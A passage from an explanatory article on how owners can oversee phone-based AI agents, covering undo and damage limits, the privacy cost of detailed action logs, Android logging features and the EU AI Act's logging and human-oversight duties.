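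Checking the agent's work afterwards works well when the agent sorts photos into albums, because the owner can see at a glance whether the albums make sense and the agent can put the photos back. It works badly when the agent orders noodles to the wrong address. The owner could check "14 Mill Lane" just as easily before the order is placed, and the mistake has no other visible effect until the courier arrives at the wrong door.

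Limits on the damage an agent can do help more here, because they don't require the owner to read anything that evening. Besides setting a budget, as in Gemini Tasks, she could allow deliveries only to addresses she has confirmed this year, which would have kept the noodles from going to Mill Lane.

Later work has extended undo to tasks with several steps. In *SagaLLM* (2025), Chang and Geng borrowed a technique from databases that pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If an agent books a hotel and then can't get a flight, it cancels the hotel. This works only if the hotel accepts the cancellation and the software detects the failure. A wrong address causes no error message, so nothing would trigger the compensating step until the owner complained.

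### The privacy cost of a detailed log

The details that make a log useful also make it sensitive. A week of complete entries could include the owner's address, the medicine she ordered, and messages to her sister. A controlling partner who knew her PIN could read all of it without searching each app.

Google faces a similar problem with another log in Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4, which records information leaving Private Compute Core, a protected part of Android that handles features such as live captions. Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (2026) describes two levels of detail. "Limited" keeps a subset of the data for up to three days, while "Detailed" keeps all the raw data for up to 12 hours. Both stop at 100 megabytes. Before switching to "Detailed", users see a warning that the raw data may contain sensitive personal information.

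Keeping the most sensitive data for the shortest time is a sensible compromise, but it works poorly for an agent's log. If the agent ordered groceries at 20:00, a 12-hour limit would delete the address at 08:00 the next day, perhaps before the owner had checked the log. The phone could instead keep the address until a few days after the delivery, then delete it and keep only the outline of the order.

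The log could also limit exposure by using placeholders like AOHP's. It could display "home address" and reveal the street only after a fingerprint check. This wouldn't stop someone who forced the owner to give a fingerprint, but it would hide the details from someone who had only borrowed the phone. Passwords and full card numbers should never be in the log, since the owner doesn't need them to find a mistake.

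Other apps could also exploit a detailed history. According to Google's *AppInteractionContract*, Android lets apps with permission read its interaction history. Google should restrict that permission tightly, because a shopping app with access could learn which competitors the owner's agent had visited.

The owner should be able to delete log entries, but anyone else who gets into the phone could then delete them too. The log could keep a line such as "Entries deleted at 18:20" without keeping what the entries contained, so the owner would know that the record was incomplete.

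### What EU law asks of riskier systems

The EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply or use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months, longer than Samsung's seven days.

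Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A thorough log alone therefore wouldn't satisfy Article 14. The Act also requires high-risk systems to help their overseers stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much.

The Act doesn't specify exactly which fields the log must contain for most high-risk systems, but it sets a minimum list for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The last two items correspond roughly to the values and the approval in the dinner example, neither of which the early Android code records.

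These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

An agent that orders noodles or groceries would normally fall outside these rules on either date, because the high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for, and household shopping isn't on the list. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a user. If a café owner had the same agent rank job applicants, that use could count as high-risk, and the logging and oversight duties could apply.
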